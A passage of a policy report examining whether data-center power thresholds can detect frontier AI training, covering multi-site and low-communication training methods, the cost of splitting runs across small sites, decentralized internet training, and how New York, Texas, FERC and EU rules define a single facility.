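A list of frontier training runs, with the sites, dates, chips and metered energy of each, would answer most of the question of how well facility power reveals frontier training. Developers have this information but publish almost none of it. Data on even ten past runs, released a year after they finished, would show how much of a campus a frontier run occupies and whether any frontier run since GPT-4 has used as little power as its 22 MW. Epoch AI now estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, but its estimates combine research, training and inference.

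Researchers would also have to properly test whether analysts can tell training from inference using power traces. They would record whole-facility load, at both fine and 15-minute resolution, at sites where the operator discloses the work, and give the traces to analysts who don't know what was disclosed. The sample should include reinforcement learning, mixed campuses, and at least a few operators who are trying to fool the analysts.

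The number of sites between 20 and 100 MW is the easiest missing figure to get, because it needs no cooperation from AI companies. Each utility already knows its large customers and their peak loads. A state commission could ask utilities for this list, and inspectors could visit a random sample of sites to find out how many contain AI chips and who uses the chips.

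## Training one model across several large data centers

Companies already train single models on chips in several buildings, and some are linking campuses hundreds of kilometers apart to do the same. With a fast enough link, this seems to reduce the chips' useful work by only a few percent. A power threshold applied to one site at a time can therefore miss much of a run. The higher legislators set the threshold to single out frontier developers, the more of a run can take place at sites below it.

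### Why companies split a run

The main reason to split training across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of the utility NextEra, who said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work." Utilities needed more than 55 months to process requests to connect loads of 200 MW or more. They also hesitate to build lines for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, because several smaller customers in different regions are easier to replace. Much of the grid's spare capacity is scattered among power plants that could each offer a few hundred megawatts.

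Microsoft and Meta both cite limited power as a reason to train across several sites. Microsoft has linked a campus in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's training systems, says energy demand and grid constraints keep a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips working in step. Shilov's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* reported in November 2026 that Google, Cisco and Marvell were all pursuing networks to join such sites across regions.

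The dates support companies' claim that grid limits led them to split training across sites, though companies that want faster grid connections have an interest in blaming the grid. Google split the training of its first Gemini models over several sites in 2023, Meta split Llama 4 across buildings for its 2025 release, and Microsoft's Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. Sanders introduced his bill in March 2026, so none of them can have been trying to get under its 20 MW limit. Epoch AI expects developers to choose a single campus whenever they can get enough power for it, because long links add engineering work and points of failure.

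### What the chips exchange

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in steps. In each step, every group of chips that holds a copy of the model processes its own slice of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each parameter that would reduce the model's errors on that slice. The groups then average their gradients and apply the average to their copies, so the copies stay identical. In this method, called synchronous training, all the chips wait for the slowest one, so a single slow cable can leave hundreds of thousands of them idle.

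Dividing the data like this is called data parallelism. Developers also divide the model itself, by putting different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism) or by splitting individual calculations among chips (tensor parallelism). Tensor parallelism needs such frequent exchanges that developers keep it within one part of a building. Data parallelism suits long distances better because the chips exchange gradients only once per step, and they can start sending gradients for the last layers while still calculating those for the earlier ones.

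### Bandwidth and delay

The time to exchange gradients between data centers is the propagation delay plus the transmission time. The delay is 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, so a 1,000 km link adds 5 milliseconds each way. The transmission time depends on the size of the gradient and the bandwidth of the link.

For Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, bandwidth matters more than distance. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient is about 6.5 terabits, which takes 6.5 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second and 0.65 seconds at 10 terabits per second. The distance would add about a hundredth of a second in either case. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that one training step for a model of this size takes 26 seconds. If the chips stopped computing during the exchange, the slower link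 would make each step 25 percent longer and the faster one 2.5 percent longer.

For large models, bandwidth matters far more than distance, and a company can buy more bandwidth. It needs more as its cluster grows, because a larger cluster finishes each training step sooner and so has to send the gradient more often.

### Adding up inside each site first

Chips could easily send far more over the long link than they need to. Hierarchical synchronization prevents this in three steps, which Nvidia describes in a post on its training software:

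1. The chips at each site divide the gradient into slices. Each chip collects all the site's versions of one slice and adds them up.
2. Each chip exchanges its total with the matching chip at the other site, and both add the two totals.
3. The chips within each site pass the finished slices around until every copy of the model has the whole result.

Only the second step uses the long link. Each site sends one summed gradient, however many copies of the model it holds.

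Nvidia tested this method in 2025 on a model with 340 billion parameters. It first ran the training on 3,072 chips in an Oracle data center in Chicago, then on the same number split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to go there and back. The two-site run was over 96 percent as fast as the single-site run, with the chips reaching 49 percent of their peak speed instead of 51.

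A synchronous run does the same arithmetic at two sites as at one, so the split should not affect the quality of the model. The test's main limitation is its small size. If the chips were H100s, the whole run drew about 4 MW, while frontier runs use tens of times as many chips. Nvidia also does not give the bandwidth between the cities, so it is hard to say how much a larger run would need.

### From neighboring buildings to distant campuses

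A training run split across buildings can draw little power in any one of them. Epoch AI believes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together, possibly all on its campus in New Albany, Ohio. It estimates that the run drew 20 to 200 MW, with a central value of 40 MW. At 40 MW, each building's share would have been 10 to 20 MW, no more than the Sanders bill's limit. This is a weak example of a loophole, because the buildings surely held other equipment and the bill counts adjacent sites together. But SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* pointed out that Google could also link its Ohio sites with those in Iowa and Nebraska and use several gigawatts to train one model.

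Meta gives the most detailed account of a production system. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings (about 140 MW if they were H100s). Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of that size across buildings ever since and kept the chips heavily used. The network between buildings has only a third to an eighth of the bandwidth it would need for every chip to send data at full speed, which is enough because only 11.3 percent of the traffic leaves a building.

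Nearly all messages between these buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, so they are connected by at most 17 km of fiber. For its next models, Meta plans to link regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and Li and colleagues prepared for this by building a test system with spools of up to 500 km of fiber. They found that data parallelism over the long link worked better for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters at a time but must still exchange gradients for all of them, so putting different layers in different buildings can be faster, in which case no building would hold the complete model.

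In tests and simulations, the right setup sped up training by up to 65 percent over the one Meta uses in production. A developer that simply connects two campuses can therefore lose a lot of computation, and Nvidia reached its 96 percent through careful engineering.

Microsoft has linked sites much farther apart. Its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, which is similar to the distance in Nvidia's test. Microsoft laid or bought 120,000 miles of fiber for the network, increasing its total mileage by more than a quarter in a year. It describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job." But when it announced the link in November 2025, it named no model trained across both sites and gave no efficiency figure. The engineering case for such a run is good, but the announcement is stronger evidence that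 Microsoft designed the network for one than that it has completed one.

A synchronous run over two campuses could be detectable because power use at both would dip at the same time. But Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes two ways of smoothing such dips besides batteries: software that adds extra work during lulls, and chips that limit their own power.

Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that by October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFibre had joined two data centers 83 km apart and was renting them out as one cluster. QTS owns the buildings, and the telecom company Zayo supplies the fiber. The stated reason is again the limits on power, land and permits at single sites. A signal crosses 83 km in under half a millisecond, so distance should not be an obstacle, but WhiteFibre has an interest in describing two sites as one machine.

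### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI worked out how a developer could train one model with 10 GW, several times the power of any campus now operating. Its plan would place data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber ring would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips, which would perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, 500 times California's threshold.

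The plan assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, so the data centers must exchange a gradient of that size at every training step. The table shows whether the network is fast enough.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) |
| Data per step | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Steps in the run | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per step, for a 100-day run | 4.8 seconds |
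| Size of the gradient at 16 bits per parameter | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it at 6 petabits per second | 190 milliseconds |
| Delay over 4,800 km | 24 milliseconds |
| Total exchange as a share of computing time | About 4.5 percent |

If the chips did nothing during each exchange, the run would take four or five days longer than at a single site. In practice the delay would be shorter, because the chips can start sending gradients before they finish a step.

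Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 15 times the 400 terabits per second that Microsoft reported in 2025 for its network between sites. The connection would still be a small part of the project's cost. Epoch AI estimates that burying the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. The data centers would cost $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

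The plan's weakest assumption is probably the amount of data in each training step. Beyond a certain amount, adding more improves the model very little. Epoch AI put that point at 1.1 billion tokens, but had to extrapolate from much smaller runs. If the true figure were half that, the developer would need twice as many steps, and exchanges between sites would take up 9 percent of the computing time unless the developer bought more bandwidth. The plan also doesn't account for the permits needed for fiber that crosses many states, and a failure at one site could hold up the other 22. On the other hand, it assumes that all the computing goes to pre-training, which is harder to spread over many sites than reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data.

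The plan is awkward for power thresholds because a company short of electricity might ordinarily choose any of its sites. A 1 GW threshold would cover none of the 23 sites. In two pairs, the plants are within about a kilometer of each other, but counting each pair as one site would still leave no site above 900 MW. A 500 MW threshold would cover six sites with a little over a third of the power. Splitting a run therefore defeats power thresholds in the range that best identifies frontier developers. A threshold of 20 or 50 MW would cover all 23 sites, but unless the law linked them, a regulator would have 23 separate entries and no record that the sites worked on one model.

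### Exchanging less often

If the developer in Epoch AI's plan could get only a tenth of the bandwidth, each exchange would take 1.9 seconds and the 100-day run would take about 140 days. Exchanging results every ten steps instead of every step would cut the added time to about four days.

Low-communication training works this way. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy on its own data for a number of steps, usually written H. The site then works out its net change, meaning the difference between the model it started with and the one it has now. A coordinator averages the net changes and uses the average to update the shared model:

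net change at a site = shared model − site's model after H steps

new shared model = shared model − outer learning rate × average net change

Every site then replaces its copy with the new shared model and continues training. The outer learning rate sets how far the shared model moves toward the average of the sites' models, and a rate of 1 makes it equal to that average. Developers usually add momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds and gives better results than plain averaging.

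A larger H means less traffic. Charles and colleagues used a simulator to estimate the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time for a model the size of Llama 3 405B. Ordinary synchronous training needed 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 60 with 50 steps between exchanges and 13 with 300 steps. Their simulator is more lenient than the worst-case calculation for Llama 3 above, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute figures.

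The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, so their average is not quite as good as a model that all the chips trained together. To measure this, Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, with the same data for each method and 30 steps between exchanges. The table gives the change in the model's error, called loss, relative to ordinary training, so a positive number is worse.

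| Model size (parameters) | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty for splitting training across sites shrinks as models grow, and with two sites it is almost zero at 10 billion parameters. The small gains with two sites come from how DiLoCo updates the model, not from the split, since DiLoCo does as well or better with a single site.

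Loss falls so slowly as compute increases that, by the relationship Charles and colleagues fitted, a 1 percent higher loss is equivalent to ordinary training with about a fifth less compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer could make up for that by training for 150 days instead of 100. Increasing H also raises the loss, though less so in larger models.

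Meta considered only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, because other methods would make it harder for its researchers to improve and debug their models. A company that can afford fast fiber has good reason to do the same. Low-communication training is more attractive to a developer that can't get the fiber or that wants to use chips wherever it can find them.

### Sites that don't wait for each other

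In the original DiLoCo, the sites wait for one another at each exchange, so a failure at one holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this dependence. A coordinator running on ordinary processors keeps the shared model. While the sites train, they send it their updates for one twenty-fourth of the model at a time, which spreads the traffic evenly. The coordinator waits briefly for slower sites and then combines the updates it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that drops out picks up the current model when it returns.

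They tested this on a model with 5 billion parameters, dividing the chips into eight groups and simulating the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip failed once a year, one would fail about every 26 seconds. The groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that can continue without the broken chips. Google's announcement gives 27 percent for a conventional version that has to stop at every failure. Scores on language and image tests were about the same for both methods.

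*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them, which many data centers could get from existing connections. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training. Across Google's experiments, models trained this way scored 64.1 percent on average, and conventionally trained ones scored 64.4 percent.

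Some of the results address Dean Ball's doubt that a run could cross sites with different types of chip. Google trained a small model on two generations of its own chips, whose speeds differed by up to 18 percent, and matched the quality of a run in which all the groups waited for one another. The faster groups waited only briefly for the slower ones, but without that wait the average score on image tests fell from about 37 to 26. Mixing chips from different manufacturers would be harder, and Google did not test it.

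The method also lets sites join a run partway through. In one experiment, a run started with four groups of chips and at times had as many as sixteen, as might happen if a company borrowed idle chips overnight. It used the same total compute as a run that stayed at four groups, finished in 62 percent of the time and scored about the same. A site could therefore contribute to a model for a few hours a night and serve customers during the day, and its permits and rated capacity would not reflect this.

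All these runs are small. The largest for which Google gives the amount of data, the 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, used roughly 3×10^22 FLOP, about 1/3,000 of California's threshold. That is a long way to extrapolate, but the results from both Google papers suggest that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If it works at the frontier, developers will need far less bandwidth between sites, whether they train at a few large sites or many smaller ones.

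## What it costs to keep every site below a threshold

Distant sites can train one model together with little loss, so a developer that wanted to stay under a power threshold would mainly have to pay for more sites. Splitting a gigawatt would take 50 sites at the Sanders bill's limit of 20 MW. It would take 21 sites to stay below 50 MW, where New York's pause starts, and 14 to stay below 75 MW, the threshold in Texas's rules for large electrical loads.

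Hardly any model needs a gigawatt to train yet. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Anthropic's most capable models may have used more. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for the biggest models of 2026. The table converts these totals into the power needed for a 100-day run on current chips, and then into the number of sites.

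| Training run | FLOP | Power for 100 days | Sites of 20 MW | Sites below 50 MW | Sites below 75 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026, at most | 10^26 | 20 MW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 100 MW | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A guess at the largest of 2026 | 1.3×10^27 | 260 MW | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| A full gigawatt | 5×10^27 | 1,000 MW | 50 | 21 | 14 |

A developer in the first row doesn't have to split its training run. Splitting matters only for the few largest runs, or when a developer wants to finish sooner. For example, five 20 MW sites would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 20 days.

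### The price of 50 sites

The best public prices come from Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run over 23 sites. The buildings and chips in that plan cost $240 billion, or $24 million per megawatt, so a gigawatt would cost about $24 billion on a single campus. Splitting it adds four main expenses:

- Burying fiber costs about $60,000 per kilometer, cable included, and the switches for each site cost $4.8 million. The estimate below keeps the plan's 4,800 km ring, which is generous. A run a tenth the size would need perhaps a sixth of the bandwidth, and the developer could choose sites closer together.
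- Each site needs its own land, road, fence and substation. The estimate assumes $20 million per site, which is a round guess and probably a high one for 20 MW, because a site that small can sometimes draw on a substation that already exists.
- Somebody has to be there day and night. One post takes about five people to fill around the clock, so three posts take 15. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, they cost $11 million per site over five years.
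- Chips sit idle while the sites exchange results. Epoch AI's design allows for up to 5 percent, which on $24 billion of buildings and equipment wastes $1.2 billion.

The first row of the next table covers grid connection, which would matter even without AI law. Utilities are so slow to connect loads of 200 MW or more that a company might choose six smaller sites for that reason alone.

| Size of each site | Sites | Fiber and switches | Land and substations | Staff, five years | Idle chips | Total | Share of $24 billion |
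|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 MW | 6 | $0.32 billion | $0.12 billion | $0.07 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 7% |
| Below 75 MW | 14 | $0.36 billion | $0.28 billion | $0.16 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.0 billion | 8% |
| Below 50 MW | 21 | $0.39 billion | $0.42 billion | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.2 billion | 9% |
| 20 MW | 50 | $0.53 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 14% |

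Idle chips are the largest item in every row, and a developer starts paying for them as soon as it trains at more than one site. Fiber is another large cost that hardly depends on the number of sites. So a company that has already split its run into six sites for lack of power would pay only about $0.3 billion more to get every site under 75 MW, and about $1.6 billion more to get them all down to 20 MW. The $1.6 billion is 7 percent of the project's cost, which is substantial but would not deter a developer that badly wants the model.

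The table leaves out some costs that are hard to price. Fifty sites need fifty sets of permits, often under different state and local rules, and each site needs enough skilled electricians nearby. Contractors probably also charge more per megawatt for small buildings, and if the difference were 10 percent, splitting would cost another $900 million. In total, a premium of 10 to 20 percent seems about right for a 20 MW limit.

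Using slower links to save on fiber would lose more money than it saved. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange results only occasionally, needs more compute to reach the same result as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI extrapolates from a penalty of 1.5 times the compute at eight sites to 6 times at 10,000, which implies about 2.1 times at 50 sites. A developer that relied on slow links would therefore waste more than half of its $24 billion worth of computing to save half a billion dollars on the network. The penalty shrinks as models grow, but it would have to shrink a great deal before slow links saved money overall.

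### What the money buys

Whether 14 percent is a lot depends on what the developer avoids by paying it.

If crossing the threshold only means registering the site and admitting inspectors, a developer has little reason to spend $3.3 billion to avoid doing so. For comparison, California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Delay costs more than paperwork. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, so $15 billion worth of chips left unused for a year would cost only about $10 billion to replace. At that rate, seven or eight months of waiting loses as much as 50 small sites cost. A sensible developer would avoid this loss by buying the chips later, but it would still fall behind its rivals. The grid may also have room for smaller sites. Epoch AI cites research by Norris and colleagues, who found 76 GW of spare capacity for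 data centers that agree to cut their power use for 22 hours a year. Still, for a rule as local and temporary as New York's, building in another state is probably easier than building 21 sites.

Under a national moratorium, the extra cost of splitting capacity across sites looks small, because the alternative is no new capacity at all. Heavier legal duties therefore give companies more incentive to split, which is a second reason for Heim and Koessler's rule that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. A 20 MW threshold would probably hold up well if it triggered only registration, but it would invite companies to design around it if it triggered a ban.

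### Modules from a factory

Modular construction makes it cheaper to build many copies of a small site. A factory fits modules, many of them the size of a shipping container, with racks, power equipment and cooling, and trucks deliver them to the site. The crew there prepares a foundation and connects electricity, water and fiber. Manufacturers sell modules of a few hundred kilowatts to a few megawatts, and customers install as many as they need. Current AI hardware fits that range, as ten of Lenovo's 72-chip racks would draw about 1.5 MW at peak.

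One module is therefore far smaller than any power threshold in current laws or bills, and a developer can stop adding modules at 19 MW as easily as at 190. Engineers design the site once and copy it 50 times, and the factory can build modules while the crew prepares the ground. This removes some of the disadvantage of small buildings. It also weakens the argument that power thresholds give regulators years of notice, because a modular site can go up much faster than a conventional one. But modular construction doesn't speed up the utility's study or a new transmission line, which often take longer than constructing the building.

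### Training over the ordinary internet

Some projects split a training run across sites so small that no power threshold could cover any of them, and connect the sites over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI calculates that standard methods would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Projects have made such runs practical for smaller models by exchanging data less often and compressing it heavily.

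In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on at most 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s. The chips alternated between computing for about 38 minutes and exchanging results for about eight minutes, so they were computing 82 percent of the time.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a much larger run. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval, and software running on a blockchain scored each participant's updates and rewarded the useful ones. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 contributed over the whole run. In each round they trained for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which the system had compressed by a factor of more than 146, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

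As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 5×10^23 FLOP. With the overhead figures used earlier, its 160 chips drew about a third of a megawatt in total.

The result is a decent model by 2023 standards. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, released that year and trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. But it did worse than Meta's model on five of the seven tests in the comparison. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the slow links.

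In *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the startup Pluralis reports a 40-day run on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, whose owners joined and left as they liked. Each machine held only one slice of the model. The run produced 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s would have, but the machines' combined peak speed was only about that of 40 H100s.

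Teutonic-I, from August 2026, came out of a contest in which participants took turns improving the current best model, and a challenger replaced it only by predicting text measurably better. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports an average of 62.3 percent on 11 tests, against 57.6 for Covenant-72B, which has about eight times as many parameters. This is weak evidence about splitting a training run, because the participants worked one after another and chose their own hardware, and the model's documentation doesn't rule out that test questions leaked into the training data. It is also unclear how a compute threshold would apply to the model, since nobody kept a total of the operations that all the participants used.

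| Run | Year | Parameters | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6×10^22 FLOP | 8,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 5×10^23 FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3×10^22 FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

A Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. If the guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP is right, the ratio is 2,600.

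In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the two would meet in 2031, but Epoch AI doubts they will, because the internet projects would struggle to collect enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein simulator Folding@home, could have performed 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. Bitcoin runs on about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI would buy roughly a gigawatt, enough for 3×10^27 FLOP, though Bitcoin pays its participants very well. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

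The runs of 2026 are consistent with that caution. Epoch AI had put the largest earlier runs at up to 6×10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B was hardly larger, let alone twenty times larger. But legal thresholds stay fixed as training runs grow. If runs grew twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's size, they would pass the EU's threshold within a year and California's within two. Even at half that rate on a log scale, or about 4.5 times a year, they would pass the EU's threshold in two years and California's in three and a half.

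### Distributed or decentralized

Because decentralized training projects share techniques with Microsoft and Google, people often discuss them together. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policymakers should keep them apart. In distributed, or multi-site, training, one organization coordinates a run over several distant sites. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. In decentralized training, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates the work. Their example is INTELLECT-1, although they note that no project had yet become fully decentralized.

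Distributed training is expected mainly to help the leading companies get around energy limits, which would strengthen their position. A regulator can still find these companies and hold them responsible.

Decentralized training worries them for two other reasons. It could spread advanced capabilities to many more people, particularly if companies stop releasing model weights. It could also make a dangerous model impossible to shut down, because a network of equals has no central operator who could be ordered to stop it. They also see real benefits, including less concentration of power in a few companies and a way to train on private data without collecting it in one place.

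Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", which means splitting a training run among several cloud providers to avoid oversight. In 2025 they thought work on customer checks was moving too slowly to prevent it. They don't think low-communication training methods make chips less important, because these methods change where the computation happens but not how much of it a model needs. Export controls on chips therefore remain useful.

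In practice, decentralized training projects still have some central control, which helps regulators because it gives them someone to contact. Covenant AI chose the model, data and training schedule for Covenant-72B, even though strangers supplied the chips. In Pluralis's run, a single component had to admit every machine, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored the model. Startups in this field also have limited money. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million of venture funding among them, which would pay for a 6 MW data center at $24 million per megawatt. Prime Intellect returned to a conventional cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project than its predecessors.

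### Who would bother

If a law counts each site separately, a large company can lawfully build 50 small ones and tell its investors about them. The fear of getting caught in a lie, which probably keeps well-known developers honest about training compute, wouldn't deter it. But large companies have little reason to split, because they prefer big campuses. Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link sites of hundreds of megawatts or more once they want 10 GW. They also already own campuses, which the Sanders bill would leave running. The company with the strongest motive to split lawfully is a well-funded newcomer that owns no campus and can't rent enough space in one, and under a national ban it would gladly pay the extra 14 percent.

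Construction costs matter little to a developer that means to break the law, because it wants a model and can rent the chips to train it. Compute thresholds apply to the whole run, so splitting it across sites helps only if nobody adds up the total. According to the *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a 2026 modeling study by MIRI's Robi Rahman finds that runs above every existing compute threshold are feasible on clusters too small to trigger monitoring requirements, at a cost that is unappealing but not prohibitive. A company with shareholders and cheaper options would have no reason to pay that cost, but a government or a very rich group might pay it.

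There are probably few such developers, and a power threshold does almost nothing about them, because the bill's moratorium restricts construction and a developer that rents chips in existing buildings doesn't build anything. Regulators would be more likely to find such a developer through cloud providers' customer records, a chip registry, or an employee's report.

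## How current megawatt rules define a single facility

Splitting a gigawatt among 50 sites helps a developer only if the law treats them as 50 facilities. The Sanders bill adds up sites under common control that are "otherwise connected," a phrase whose meaning is unsettled. Several other megawatt-based rules already exist or are close to taking effect. Governments wrote most of them to protect the grid, electricity customers and neighbors, and none is meant to make AI models safer. But legislators tend to copy definitions that already work elsewhere, so a future AI law could easily adopt one of these rules' definitions of a facility.

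| Rule | Purpose | Number and what it measures | What counts as one facility | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Executive Order 62 | Study the effects of data centers before permitting more | 50 MW that the site consumes or can consume | Facilities on the same site or contiguous sites | In force since July 14 |
| New York's Responsible Data Center Development Act | One-year pause, new rate classes | 20 MW of peak demand | Facilities at the same site under common ownership or control | Passed in June, on its way to the governor |
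| Texas SB 6 | Reliable grid, no stranded costs | 75 MW of load in a connection request | Total load at a single site | Law since June 2025, main rule adopted in September 2026 |
| FERC's suggested definition | Fair terms for large loads on the transmission grid | 50 MW of peak load | A single site behind one or more points of interconnection | Preliminary, from June 2026 |
| Federal permitting order of July 2025 | Build AI data centers faster | More than 100 MW of new load for AI | One facility | In force |
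| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Track energy use | 500 kW of installed IT power | A structure or group of structures | In force, with yearly reports |

### New York's 50 MW pause

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, directing the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding large data centers. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of their effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers to the state's grid, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025.

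The order's definition of a data center has several parts, which Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) sets out. It begins with "a facility or group of facilities located on the same site or contiguous sites" that houses servers or other computing or telecommunications equipment for storing, processing, distributing or managing data. That equipment must also meet three conditions:

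- It contains uninterruptible power supplies, specialized cooling or cybersecurity systems.
- It provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock.
- It consumes, or can consume, 50 MW or more.

Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care fall outside the definition.

The summary contains no ownership test. Read literally, the order would count two unrelated companies' 30 MW buildings on adjoining lots as one 60 MW data center, which the Sanders bill would not do. The order would count one owner's two 30 MW buildings a mile apart as two small data centers. The only test is whether the land adjoins, which suits a study of local noise and water use.

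Two parts of the definition fit frontier training badly. A company that trains models on its own chips isn't obviously providing storage, cloud computing or content delivery to anyone, while a site that runs a chatbot comes much closer to doing so. The company could also argue that its cluster is mainly for research, but this would probably fail, since Davis Polk gives quantum computing and biomedicine as examples of exempt research. Oddly, a frontier training site still has better arguments for escaping the pause than an inference site does.

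The larger gap is in which permits the pause covers. It doesn't apply to local approvals such as zoning and building permits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that a project that needs no discretionary DEC approval may be able to go ahead. Davis Polk adds that routine DEC filings, such as registrations and coverage under existing general permits, still have "a clear path forward." So in principle a developer could build 200 MW in New York this year on a site that raises no wetland, air or water questions for the state. The power threshold is limited in this way because the duty it triggers is to wait for an environmental permit.

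According to Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) may require an applicant to state in writing whether its project is a data center before it accepts the application as complete. This makes it harder for a developer to disguise a data center as a "light industrial" building. The DEC could just as easily ask whether the building will share work with computing sites elsewhere, but the moratorium order doesn't tell it to.

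Lawyers disagree about how long the pause will last. Kosek and Lee read the order as requiring the final study within 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline in it. Hochul has spoken of a pause of about a year. Under either reading, the pause ends when the study is published, so a late study would prolong it.

### Designing for 49 MW

Nine days after Hochul signed the order, Davis Polk was advising clients with early-stage projects to consider restructuring them below 50 MW. This is ordinary legal advice that developers can follow openly, and it is fairly direct evidence that a threshold attached to a construction freeze changes what they plan.

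A project with a 49 MW utility contract could still fall under the order, because the threshold depends on what a facility "can consume." If a developer signs up for that much but builds enough transformer capacity, cooling and floor space for 80 MW, the site could draw more than 50 MW as soon as the utility allowed it, and the DEC could reasonably count it. A careful developer would therefore limit the equipment as well as the contract. Building in phases on the same land doesn't avoid the threshold either, because the order adds up facilities on one site and covers expansions, and New York separately restricts the review of a single project in segments.

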